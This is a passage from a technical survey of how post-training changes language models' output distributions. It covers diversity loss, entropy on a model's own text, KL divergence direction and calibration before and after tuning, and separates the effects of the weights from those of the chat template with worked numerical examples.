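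One of their experiments shows that the text matters a great deal. A base version's branching factor dropped quickly when they began its reply with a few words in the style of a tuned version. They suggest that tuning mainly steers the model towards openings, such as "Sure", that lead to predictable text the base version could already produce. The experiment supports this explanation for part of the gap between the versions, because the base version's weights stayed the same.

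### Where Olmo 3 loses diversity

A model with low token entropy can still give answers that differ in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the variety of answers from 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, converted each answer to a vector that represents its meaning, and averaged the distances between the vectors.

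Three lines of training start from the same base version. The Think models learn to write out their reasoning, the Instruct models answer directly, and the RL-Zero models go straight to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base version's diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
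| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The same training method had very different effects in different lines. Karouzos and colleagues link this to the data, because the Think models' SFT answers came from only two teacher models, whereas the Instruct data had more sources. DPO removed more diversity from Instruct than from Think, but Think had lost most of its diversity before DPO. The two lines also aren't independent, because Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. That stage recovered a median of 40% of the diversity lost in Think's SFT.

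To test whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of diversity, they gave the Think models an empty thinking section so that the models answered at once. Diversity generally stayed as low as before, with small increases on two tasks, while accuracy fell by 8% on an instruction-following test and 32% on geometry problems. The loss evidently comes from the trained weights rather than the written reasoning. However, an empty thinking section is unusual input for these models, and the measurements cover only final answers.

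Some of the lost diversity was among incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared correct answers alone, only 38% of the loss remained on the programming test MBPP, but 83% remained on the instruction-following test, so most of the loss on the second test was among answers that met the requirements.

Variety in wording and variety in meaning can also change in opposite directions. On story prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base version to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher therefore can't infer a loss of ideas from token entropy, or vice versa. All the samples used a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens every version's distribution, so these figures don't describe the models' unmodified distributions.

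### Whose text the versions read

The probabilities for the first token of a reply depend only on the prompt, but those for later tokens also depend on the reply so far. That text can come from the base version, the tuned version or a person, and the choice can change which version has the sharper distribution.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback. On text it had generated, the tuned version gave its most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9. The base version stayed well below 0.7, both on text it had generated and on text written by people. On text written by people, the tuned version was no sharper than the base version, and it gave slightly more tokens a probability above $10^{-8}$.

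The tuned versions also predicted existing text worse than the base versions did, in collections of assistant conversations as well as web pages and scientific papers. Further training on the same collections didn't close the gap. So the tuned versions' greater confidence applied to the text they write themselves, not to language in general.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar pattern in newer models and separated some of its causes. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text without a chat template. The two measurements differ in author, format and kind of text, so the researchers also collected replies to the same 20 prompts from Llama and four other models. They then ran Llama on each reply formatted as an assistant's turn, as a user's turn and without a template.

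The instruction-tuned version had lower entropy on its own replies than on the other models' in all three formats, with the largest gap in the assistant's turn. Placing any reply in the assistant's turn also lowered its entropy. The base version had almost the same entropy on these replies regardless of which model wrote them, and the format had only a modest effect. When the researchers repeated the test on all five models, each had its lowest entropy on its own text, which suggests that the first result wasn't simply due to Llama's replies being easier to predict.

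The size of this effect depends on the model. It was absent at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The base version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 showed essentially no effect. It appeared after SFT, but only in the assistant's turn. After DPO it appeared in all three formats, and reinforcement learning increased it. Comparing SFT and DPO checkpoints could therefore give different results depending on whether the text is in an assistant's turn.

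Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the lower entropy as a sign that the model recognises its own text. At least part of it may have a simpler explanation, which is that models predicted the next tokens more confidently when the preceding ones were unsurprising. Even the base version's entropy fell as it wrote at a low temperature, though it stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1. Top-p sampling also removes surprising tokens, so it may have contributed to the decline that Yang and colleagues measured over the course of replies.

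Tuned versions tended to have a topic fixed before the first token, and their entropy rose when the researchers forced the reply to open on a different topic. A forced opening that suits the base version may therefore raise the tuned version's entropy above its normal level.

No single kind of text is neutral between the two versions. The tuned version's replies show how it behaves for users, but they put the base version in contexts it might seldom reach. The base version's continuations create the same problem for the tuned version. Text written by people comes from neither version, but it more closely resembles the base version's training data. The best comparison measures both versions on all three kinds of text, in the same format, and reports the results separately.

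### Choosing a direction for KL divergence

KL divergence averages over the first of its two distributions, so their order determines whose text it is measured on. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$ averages over text the tuned version would generate. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) calls this the reverse KL, and it is the penalty in most reinforcement learning. The forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{tuned}})$, averages over text the base version would generate. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) explains that using the forward KL as a training penalty discourages a model from dropping solutions that the original model could produce.

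The reverse KL is more sensitive to new behaviour and the forward KL to lost behaviour. Suppose a base version writes half its replies in style X and half in style Y.

| Tuned version's use of Y | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 0.0001% | 0.69 | 6.21 |

The reverse KL never exceeds 0.69 nats in this example, no matter how far tuning lowers the probability of Y, while the forward KL has no upper limit. If the two versions' distributions were swapped, so that tuning introduced Y instead of removing it, the values in the two columns would swap too. Reporting only the reverse KL can therefore make a nearly complete loss of some behaviour look modest.

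*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that the forward KL is hard to use in training when it requires samples from a target distribution that can't be sampled. A researcher comparing two released versions doesn't have this problem, because both can be sampled. For either direction of the KL, the samples must come from the first distribution in the formula. Otherwise the result only describes how the versions differ along the chosen text, as with the curves on harmful answers.

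### Ranking the tuned version's tokens under the base version

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced a measure based on rank instead of probability. The tuned version generates a reply by always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the researcher gives the base version the same preceding text and finds where the chosen token ranks among the base version's predictions. A position is unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

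Lin and colleagues found that 77.7% of positions across 1,000 prompts were unshifted and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. The shifted tokens mostly concerned style, such as "However" and "Thank", or safety, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Shifts became rarer later in the reply. Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from pretraining.

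This measure does not detect sharpening, because sharpening preserves rank. In the invented example, A ranks first in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, so the position counts as unshifted even though A rose from 0.40 to 0.72. The measure also does not detect the refusal opening's rise from sixteenth place to third, because the opening did not reach first place. The position counts as shifted only in the safety-tuned version, where "I" ranks first.

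In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) used the same ranks on larger Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models and on OLMo. Disagreement between the base and tuned versions was concentrated where the base version was uncertain. On math problems, when Llama 2 70B gave its top token a probability below 0.1, the tuned version chose a different token more than 90% of the time. When the distribution is this flat, a small change in log-odds can move a token many places. If the top token has a probability of 0.06 and the tenth has 0.04, the log-odds between them are only 0.41. A shifted position can therefore involve a smaller change in log-odds than an unshifted one.

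Still, these few positions can matter greatly. Fei and colleagues let a small tuned model supply words wherever a large base model was uncertain, which affected about 10% of the output. With help from the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the Llama 2 70B base model's average score on eleven tests rose from 33.8 to 57.9, slightly above the 70B chat model's 56.7.

In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to two kinds of further training on reasoning problems, SFT and GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt.

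| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Their "base" models, such as Qwen3-8B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1, had already been post-trained, so the figures show the effect of an additional stage, not the whole change since pretraining. The SFT and GRPO runs also used different learning rates and amounts of data. Still, a difference in this direction is expected, because SFT trains a model on text that someone else wrote, while GRPO rewards answers that the model has just produced, whose tokens usually rank high already.

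Zhang and colleagues conclude that GRPO makes smaller but better-targeted changes. Their benchmark scores at least show that fewer shifts don't mean less improvement. For Qwen3-8B, the average score on general reasoning rose from 60.2 to 61.7 with SFT and to 63.8 with GRPO.

All these studies use only text the tuned version wrote, which makes the versions look more alike than they are. When the base version would have chosen a different token, the method counts one disagreement and then continues from the tuned version's token. The base version might have written something entirely different if it had continued from its own token. If each token had an independent 77.7% chance of matching, the two versions would write the same first 20 tokens in fewer than 1% of replies.

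The method also can't detect what tuning removed, because those tokens never appear in the tuned version's replies. Having the base version write the text and ranking its tokens under the tuned version would reveal them. If tuning had removed a kind of answer that the base version often gives, the original measurement could show few shifts and the reversed one many.

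## Calibration before and after tuning

Sharpening makes a model more confident in its likeliest answers, which is justified only if those answers are also right more often. Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often its answers are right. Researchers often say that tuning destroys calibration, which can mean either that a tuned version's confidence no longer matches its accuracy or that its probabilities no longer help to tell right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling the probabilities can fix the first problem but not the second.

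### What a probability claims

If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.30 as the capital of Australia, a researcher can interpret the number in three ways. As a text forecast, it means 30% of documents like this one continue with "Sydney". As a correctness forecast, it means "Sydney" has a 30% chance of being right, which is far too high. As an action frequency, it means the model will write "Sydney" in about 30 of 100 samples.

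Prediction loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so it rewards accurate predictions of what the text says next, even when that is false. When the text is reliable, as in exam papers with answer keys, these predictions are also good estimates of which answer is correct. Suppose a model can't tell a set of questions apart, and the key lists A for 70% of them and B for the rest. Giving A a probability of 0.70 on each question then minimizes the loss and is also calibrated for correctness.

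Training on rewards, by contrast, can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose A is the right answer to 70% of a set of questions and B to the other 30%, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Always answering A earns 0.70 on average, while answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. The average reward is therefore highest when the model gives A a probability of 1. A KL penalty limits the shift, but with a strength of $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal solution still raises the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.99. Preference optimisation is even less tied to correctness, because it favours whichever answer the judge preferred.

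If training teaches the model to reason in writing before it answers, the first-token probability of A also no longer equals how often the model chooses A.

### Measures of calibration

Let $c_i$ be the model's confidence in answer $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

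$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score and the log loss instead score every answer separately:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{log\ loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl[z_i \ln c_i + (1-z_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

Lower values are better for all three. Suppose two versions of a model each answer 100 two-option questions. The base version has a confidence of 0.70 on every question and gets 70 right, while the tuned version has a confidence of 0.95 on every question and gets 75 right.

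| | Base | Tuned | Tuned, log-odds divided by 2.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Right answers | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.228 | 0.188 |
| Log loss | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The tuned version gets more answers right but scores worse on all three measures. Dividing its log-odds by 2.68 (a temperature of 2.68) lowers its confidence to 0.75 without changing any answer, and it then has a better Brier score and log loss than the base version. With 75 right answers, the lowest log loss that any constant confidence could reach is 0.56. The other 0.23 of the tuned version's original 0.79 comes from its confidence being 0.95 instead of 0.75, so the tuned version was miscalibrated but had not lost knowledge.

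A low ECE doesn't show that confidence is useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that giving every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy produces an ECE of zero. The base version in the example does this, so its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and its AUC is 0.5. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a worse case, in which training on calibration error alone brought the ECE close to zero but left the model guessing, with an accuracy of 25%.

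ECE values from different papers are often not comparable. Some researchers use bins of equal width, while others put the same number of answers in each bin. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also distinguishes an ECE based on the most probable answer from one that uses the probability of every option.

### Repairing confidence with a temperature

The rescaled version's ECE of zero is no evidence that rescaling works, because the factor of 2.68 came from the same 100 questions. On another 100 questions of equal difficulty, the number of right answers would vary with a standard deviation of about 4. If the model got only 60 of 100 harder questions right, a confidence of 0.75 would be 0.15 too high. A researcher therefore has to fit the factor on one set of questions and test it on another.

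Even a factor that passes this test may fail on a different kind of question. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) asked 12 tuned checkpoints whether their own answers were correct, recalibrated the probability of "yes" with a flexible curve, and kept only answers with a probability above 0.75. When he fitted the curve on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions, he kept 29% of the answers. Less than 75% of those were right, so they scored worse than answering nothing. A curve fitted on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA.

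The idea that adjusting the temperature could restore a tuned language model's calibration goes back at least to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested Anthropic's base models, which ranged from 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing an option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, so even the base models were well calibrated only when the questions were suitably formatted.

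In a quick additional experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested versions of the same models after reinforcement learning from human feedback. These looked very overconfident, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. With two options, that temperature lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.76. Because the same value worked on all three, the correction probably didn't result from overfitting. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct.

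In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base version of GPT-4 and the version tuned with human feedback did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. Later papers cite the report as evidence that post-training worsened GPT-4's calibration. Together, these findings suggest that tuning changed the model's confidence much more than its knowledge, as in the invented example.

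A single temperature cannot correct every calibration error. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. The log-odds of 1.0 are infinite, so dividing them by a temperature leaves them unchanged, and one wrong answer at that confidence makes the log loss infinite. Post-training may also affect some questions more than others. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) allows for this by assuming that the relation between a model's margin for its answer and its chance of being right varies by question. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, a temperature reduced the ECE of a DPO model only from 0.195 to 0.113, while further fine-tuning aimed at calibration reduced it to 0.024.

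### Calibration over meanings

Letter probabilities can't measure confidence in open-ended answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different token sequences with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore grouped answers by meaning. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1 and used the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 samples mean Paris, the confidence is 0.70. For a calibrated model, the most common meaning is correct on 70% of the questions with that confidence.

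The prediction loss isn't defined in terms of meanings, so it isn't obvious that a base version should be calibrated over them. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this calibration by arguing that a miscalibrated model could still lower its loss with a simple adjustment. Suppose a model gives its most common meaning a probability of 70%, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Reducing the total probability of all answers with that meaning from 0.70 to 0.60, and scaling the others up, would lower the loss by about 0.023 nats per question. If this adjustment is easy to learn, pretraining should already have made it. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds the easy adjustments, and have only partial theoretical support for this.

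The adjustment is easy only if the network can predict, before the first token, which meanings its answer is likely to have. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France but not for a mathematics problem that the model solves in several written steps. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of final answers directly from the question. Models whose add-ons predicted this distribution well were also better calibrated.

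More than 650 tests covered base and tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two mathematics datasets and two sets of factual questions. Every prompt contained five worked examples. Nearly all the base versions, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered with a word or a sentence. Many tuned versions were overconfident.

The base version of Mistral 7B and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than a version that had also undergone DPO, so in this family calibration worsened at the DPO stage. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO does not. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO, but it doesn't predict that DPO must destroy it, and a single family can't show that it usually does.

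Base versions also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step about mathematics, but they became underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 make many different mistakes, the confidence is only 0.60, although the most common answer is almost always right on such questions. Tuned versions that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder mathematics dataset, so no single rescaling of their confidence could correct both.

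Sampling can also fail when a tuned version gives the same answer every time, because its measured confidence is then 1.0 whether the answer is right or wrong. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten samples for each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. All ten fell into one group for 28.5% of the questions with the tuned Qwen3 14B and 1.0% with its base version. The share was 4.0% after DPO in the Mistral family and 0.5% in Tülu 3, so the effect depends heavily on the model or the training recipe. It also depends on the grouping method. In Liu's main test, the share rose from 40% with grouping by word overlap to 79% with grouping by similarity of meaning.

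### Separating the weights from the chat template

Most comparisons of calibration give the tuned version a chat template and the base version plain text. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense also ran the tuned versions without their templates, to separate the effect of tuning from that of the template. They read the probabilities of the letters A to D after "Answer:" on MMLU and obtained these calibration errors.

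| Model | Base, plain | Tuned, plain | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

With plain text, tuning raised the calibration error by 13.1 points on average, and the template added another 2.7. Most of the increase therefore comes from the weights. The effect of tuning alone varied widely between models, adding 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 32 for Gemma 3 4B. Accuracy rose in every pair, by 3.7 points on average without the template.

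The 2.7 points aren't purely an effect of the markers, because the template prompt also words the instruction slightly differently and the design has no base version with a chat template. The paper describes including all four options in the calibration calculation, but its largest errors are too big for that. A version that puts all its probability on one letter and is right 58% of the time has an ECE of 0.42 for the chosen letter and 0.21 over all four options. Gemma 3 4B has 58% accuracy and a reported error of 0.42, which suggests that the reported errors cover only the chosen letter.

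The Brier score also worsened in all six pairs, even though accuracy rose. The tuned versions' unadjusted probabilities are therefore worse forecasts, but they don't necessarily contain less information. In the invented example, the tuned version also had a worse Brier score until its confidence was rescaled.

### Confidence in an answer the model has given

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured each model's confidence that a proposed answer was correct, using the probability of "true", a stated percentage and a choice among phrases from "very low" to "very high". For every model and method, the tuned version had a larger calibration error than the base version, with or without the template. But when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", the template lowered the tuned version's error in three of the six models. Whether a template helps or harms calibration can therefore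 depend on how confidence is measured.

For all six tuned versions with templates, stated percentages had a larger error than the probability of "true". This seems to contradict *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), which found that GPT-4's stated confidence was much better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling. However, the newer test penalizes high percentages unusually heavily because it presents all four options in turn, and three are wrong. A model that always states 95% would have an error of 0.70.

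The models were also more confident in a proposed answer when it was in the assistant's turn instead of the user's. Their confidence rose by an average of 16 points when measured by the probability of "true", 18 by percentages and 27 by phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. The researchers inserted every option in turn, so the models had not chosen most of these answers, and the effect comes from the role label rather than from having generated the answer. Greater confidence didn't always mean worse calibration. For Qwen3 4B, the probability of "true" rose by 16 points, but the calibration error was almost unchanged.

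### Before and after preference optimisation

Moon compared checkpoints saved after supervised fine-tuning with those saved after preference optimisation, in Olmo 3, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. This was to isolate the effect of one training stage. He used 500 questions from a corrected version of MMLU, with the options in four orders, and subtracted accuracy from the mean probability of the chosen option.

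This measure of overconfidence rose in all four families, by an average of 0.093 (95% confidence interval 0.084 to 0.101). Accuracy changed by −0.005, with an interval that includes zero, so the probability of the chosen option must have risen by 0.088. The rise in overconfidence was the same size on questions where the letters held at least half of the probability at both stages, so a change in option mass doesn't explain it.

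Moon then fitted a separate temperature to each checkpoint, and the later checkpoint needed a higher one in every family. At these temperatures, the calibration errors of the two stages differed by at most 0.015 and their AUCs by at most 0.016. The probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before, so preference optimisation had mostly sharpened the distribution. The four families are not fully independent, because their preference data come from only two lineages. The comparison also has no base version, so it doesn't measure what supervised fine-tuning had already changed.

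### The decision token after reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of its answer letter can be almost useless as a measure of confidence. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, sampled 64 reasoned answers to each question from three Qwen3 models. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of the tokens that gave the final decision had a probability above 0.99, whether the decision was right or wrong.

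To find out why, they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different answer. The decision changed in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision again had a probability close to 1. The final token evidently reflects the conclusion of the preceding text and is little affected by any remaining doubt about the question.

The model's uncertainty can still appear in how often its sampled reasoning reaches each answer. If 48 of 64 samples conclude A and 16 conclude B, each with near certainty, the estimated probability that the model chooses A is 0.75. In any single sample, the probability of A at the final token would be close to 1 or 0.

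Yaldiz and colleagues also trained the models with supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the results in percent were as follows.

| | 1.7B, accuracy | 1.7B, ECE | 8B, accuracy | 8B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.5 | 29.9 | 80.5 | 16.8 |
| After SFT | 68.6 | 7.4 | 81.3 | 6.0 |
| After GRPO | 73.7 | 24.4 | 83.8 | 14.8 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model's ECE falls slightly after GRPO, but only because the model gets more answers right. Its confidence stays close to 100%. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its accuracy and ECE add up to its mean confidence. For this model, the sum is 97.4% before GRPO and 98.1% after it.

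The much lower error after supervised fine-tuning can't be attributed to the training method alone either. The fine-tuned models answered directly, without reasoning, and had trained on exactly that decision token. The starting models had also already been through post-training, so the table has no results for a true base version. It does show that further tuning can sharply improve calibration when the loss applies directly to the probability being measured.

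Asking a reasoning model to state its confidence doesn't avoid the problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B and two other models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and that they also stated high confidence in wrong answers. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for miscalibration lowered Qwen3's ECE but didn't improve its AUC. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

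### Does tuning destroy calibration?

The claim is well supported for letter probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Tuning increased the calibration error in all six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, even when both models in a pair received the same plain prompt. Moon's checkpoints show that preference optimisation can increase this error without changing accuracy. Results from the Mistral family suggest that the same stage is responsible when researchers measure confidence over meanings.

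The claim that tuning destroys calibration is too broad if "tuning" includes every kind of further training. Supervised fine-tuning did little harm to calibration in the Mistral family and greatly reduced calibration error in the Qwen3 experiments. The result can also depend on the task. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found no consistent change in calibration after fine-tuning in models that process both images and text. The claim also doesn't apply where the base version wasn't calibrated to begin with, as when base versions reasoned about mathematics.

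There is much less evidence that tuning removes information about which answers are right. Moon's AUCs hardly changed, and using one temperature per checkpoint removed nearly all the difference in calibration error between stages. The strongest evidence of lost information comes from questions where all the sampled answers agree, but even then the token probabilities may retain some of it. On the TruthfulQA questions where Liu's samples all fell into one group, sampling had an AUC of 0.5 and token entropy had an AUC of 0.60. Repeating Moon's test with the base versions included would show whether the earlier stages of tuning also preserve this information.

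## Separating a change in behaviour from a measurement artefact

Format, tokens, sampling settings, readout and sharpening can each produce a difference between two versions, so researchers need a standard for deciding when training has changed the model's behaviour. A workable standard is to count a difference as a change in behaviour if it appears in what the model writes under stated conditions and persists across reasonable changes of format and readout. A change of format, such as giving the speakers different labels, is reasonable if it leaves the request the same and a user or developer might plausibly make it. A difference that exists only because of how the researcher obtained the probabilities is a measurement artefact.

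A change in behaviour can be real even if it appears only in one format. If a version refuses harmful requests only inside its chat template, nearly all its users will see it refuse, because they reach it through the template. But any claim about the change must name that format. It may be correct to write "With its chat template, the safety-tuned version refuses 95% of these requests". The broader claim "safety tuning made the model refuse these requests" would mislead a developer who runs the same weights on plain text.

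### The crossed design

In the invented example, the refusal opening has a probability of 0.01 in the base version on plain text and 0.95 in the safety-tuned version with its chat template, so the two measurements differ in both weights and format. A crossed design adds the base version with the chat template and the safety-tuned version on plain text. Suppose it gives these probabilities, with the log-odds against all other openings in brackets:

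| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.01 (−4.60) | 0.20 (−1.39) |
| Safety-tuned | 0.38 (−0.49) | 0.95 (2.94) |

The usual comparison, from the top left to the bottom right, gives a difference of 7.54 in log-odds. If the researcher changes the weights first and then adds the template, the weights contribute 4.11 and the template 3.43. In the other order, the template contributes 3.21 and the weights 4.33. Neither order is more correct, so it is reasonable to average them. With $L$ for log-odds, $b$ and $s$ for the base and safety-tuned weights, and $p$ and $c$ for the plain and chat formats, the average effect of the weights is

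$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(L_{sp} - L_{bp}) + (L_{sc} - L_{bc})\right] = 4.22$$

The same calculation gives 3.32 for the template, so about 44% of the difference in the usual comparison comes from the template rather than from safety tuning.

The interaction is the amount by which the effect of the weights depends on the format:

$$(L_{sc} - L_{bc}) - (L_{sp} - L_{bp}) = 4.33 - 4.11 \approx 0.2$$

### Choosing a scale

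An interaction of 0.2 is small compared with effects of about 4. Measured in probabilities, however, the interaction is 0.38, larger than the effect of tuning on plain text, and ratios of probabilities give a third result.

| Scale | Effect of tuning, plain text | Effect of tuning, chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | +4.11 | +4.33 |
| Probability | +0.37 | +0.75 |
| Ratio of probabilities | 38 times | 4.75 times |

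Depending on the scale, the effect of tuning was about the same in both formats, twice as large with the template, or eight times as large without it. All three comparisons are arithmetically correct, so a researcher has to choose a scale and justify the choice, preferably before seeing the results.

Log-odds are useful for studying what training did to the model, because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty shifts them, in the ideal case, by an amount that depends on the rewards. If refusals earn the same advantage in both formats, their log-odds should rise equally in both, making the interaction between training and format zero. A large interaction in log-odds would suggest that training taught the model something specific to one format.

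Probabilities suit questions about what users will see. An increase from 0.20 to 0.95 means 75 more refusals per hundred requests, and an increase from 0.01 to 0.38 means 37 more. Ratios of probabilities are common for rare events, where they nearly equal ratios of odds, but they can't exceed 5 when the starting probability is 0.20. Whichever scale a study uses, it should report all four probabilities so that readers can calculate the other measures.

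Some interactions don't depend on the scale. If the template made refusals more likely in the tuned version and less likely in the base version, no scale that preserves the order of the probabilities could remove the interaction.

### When a combination is missing

Many studies still only compare base models given raw text with post-trained models given their own chat templates. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) does this with 14 pairs of models to measure how much less the post-trained versions gain from additional computation when they answer. It uses the same sampling settings for both versions, but the measured difference in gain still combines the effects of training and format.

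In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) ran three of the four combinations on eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. He asked the models about themselves and had another model judge whether each reply contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just a language model", or claimed feelings or experiences. The average rates were as follows.

| Reply contains | Base, plain | Instruction-tuned, plain | Instruction-tuned, template |
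|---|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| A claim of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

On plain text, the instruction-tuned versions made claims of experience almost three times as often as the base versions. The decline from 5.5% to 1% in the usual comparison appears only when the tuned versions receive their template. Tuning and the template both raised the rate of disclaimers, and 24 points of the 41-point increase were already present on plain text. The averages come from only ten prompts, but the template raised disclaimers and lowered claims of experience in all eight tuned models.

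Comparing base and tuned models on the same prompt can also show that tuning made little difference. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) edited models' internal states to make them answer with a particular fact from a list. Within the Qwen family, the only large gap in success rate came from the chat template. The edit worked on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in 72.2% of cases with a plain prompt and in 48.0% with the template.

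Maczan didn't run the base versions with a template, so we can't tell from his results whether the template would also change a base version's replies. Base versions sometimes can't give usable replies with a template. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish after chat-formatted prompts, so a refusal probability measured on those prompts would be meaningless. The paper instead compared the base version on plain text with the tuned version in its template, and acknowledges that this mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of the template. But Kissane and colleagues got usable replies from the base version of Qwen 1.5 with its chat template, so it is worth trying a base version with a template.

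Another solution is to use a shared format without chat markers. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gave both versions of seven models the same six worked examples followed by the test item. It also included chat-mode answers from most of the tuned versions, so the effect of format can be estimated separately. However, the worked examples may teach both versions the task and so hide some of the difference in what they would do without examples.

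With three combinations, a researcher can still divide the 7.54 in the invented example into 4.11 for the weights and 3.43 for the template. But this split uses only one of the two orders in which the weights and template can be changed, and the interaction between them remains unknown.

### The other controls, in order

The crossed design separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the format, but other errors can affect all four measurements. The order of the remaining controls matters because a mistake in an early one can invalidate the later ones. For example, precise confidence intervals are useless if the two versions received different tokens.

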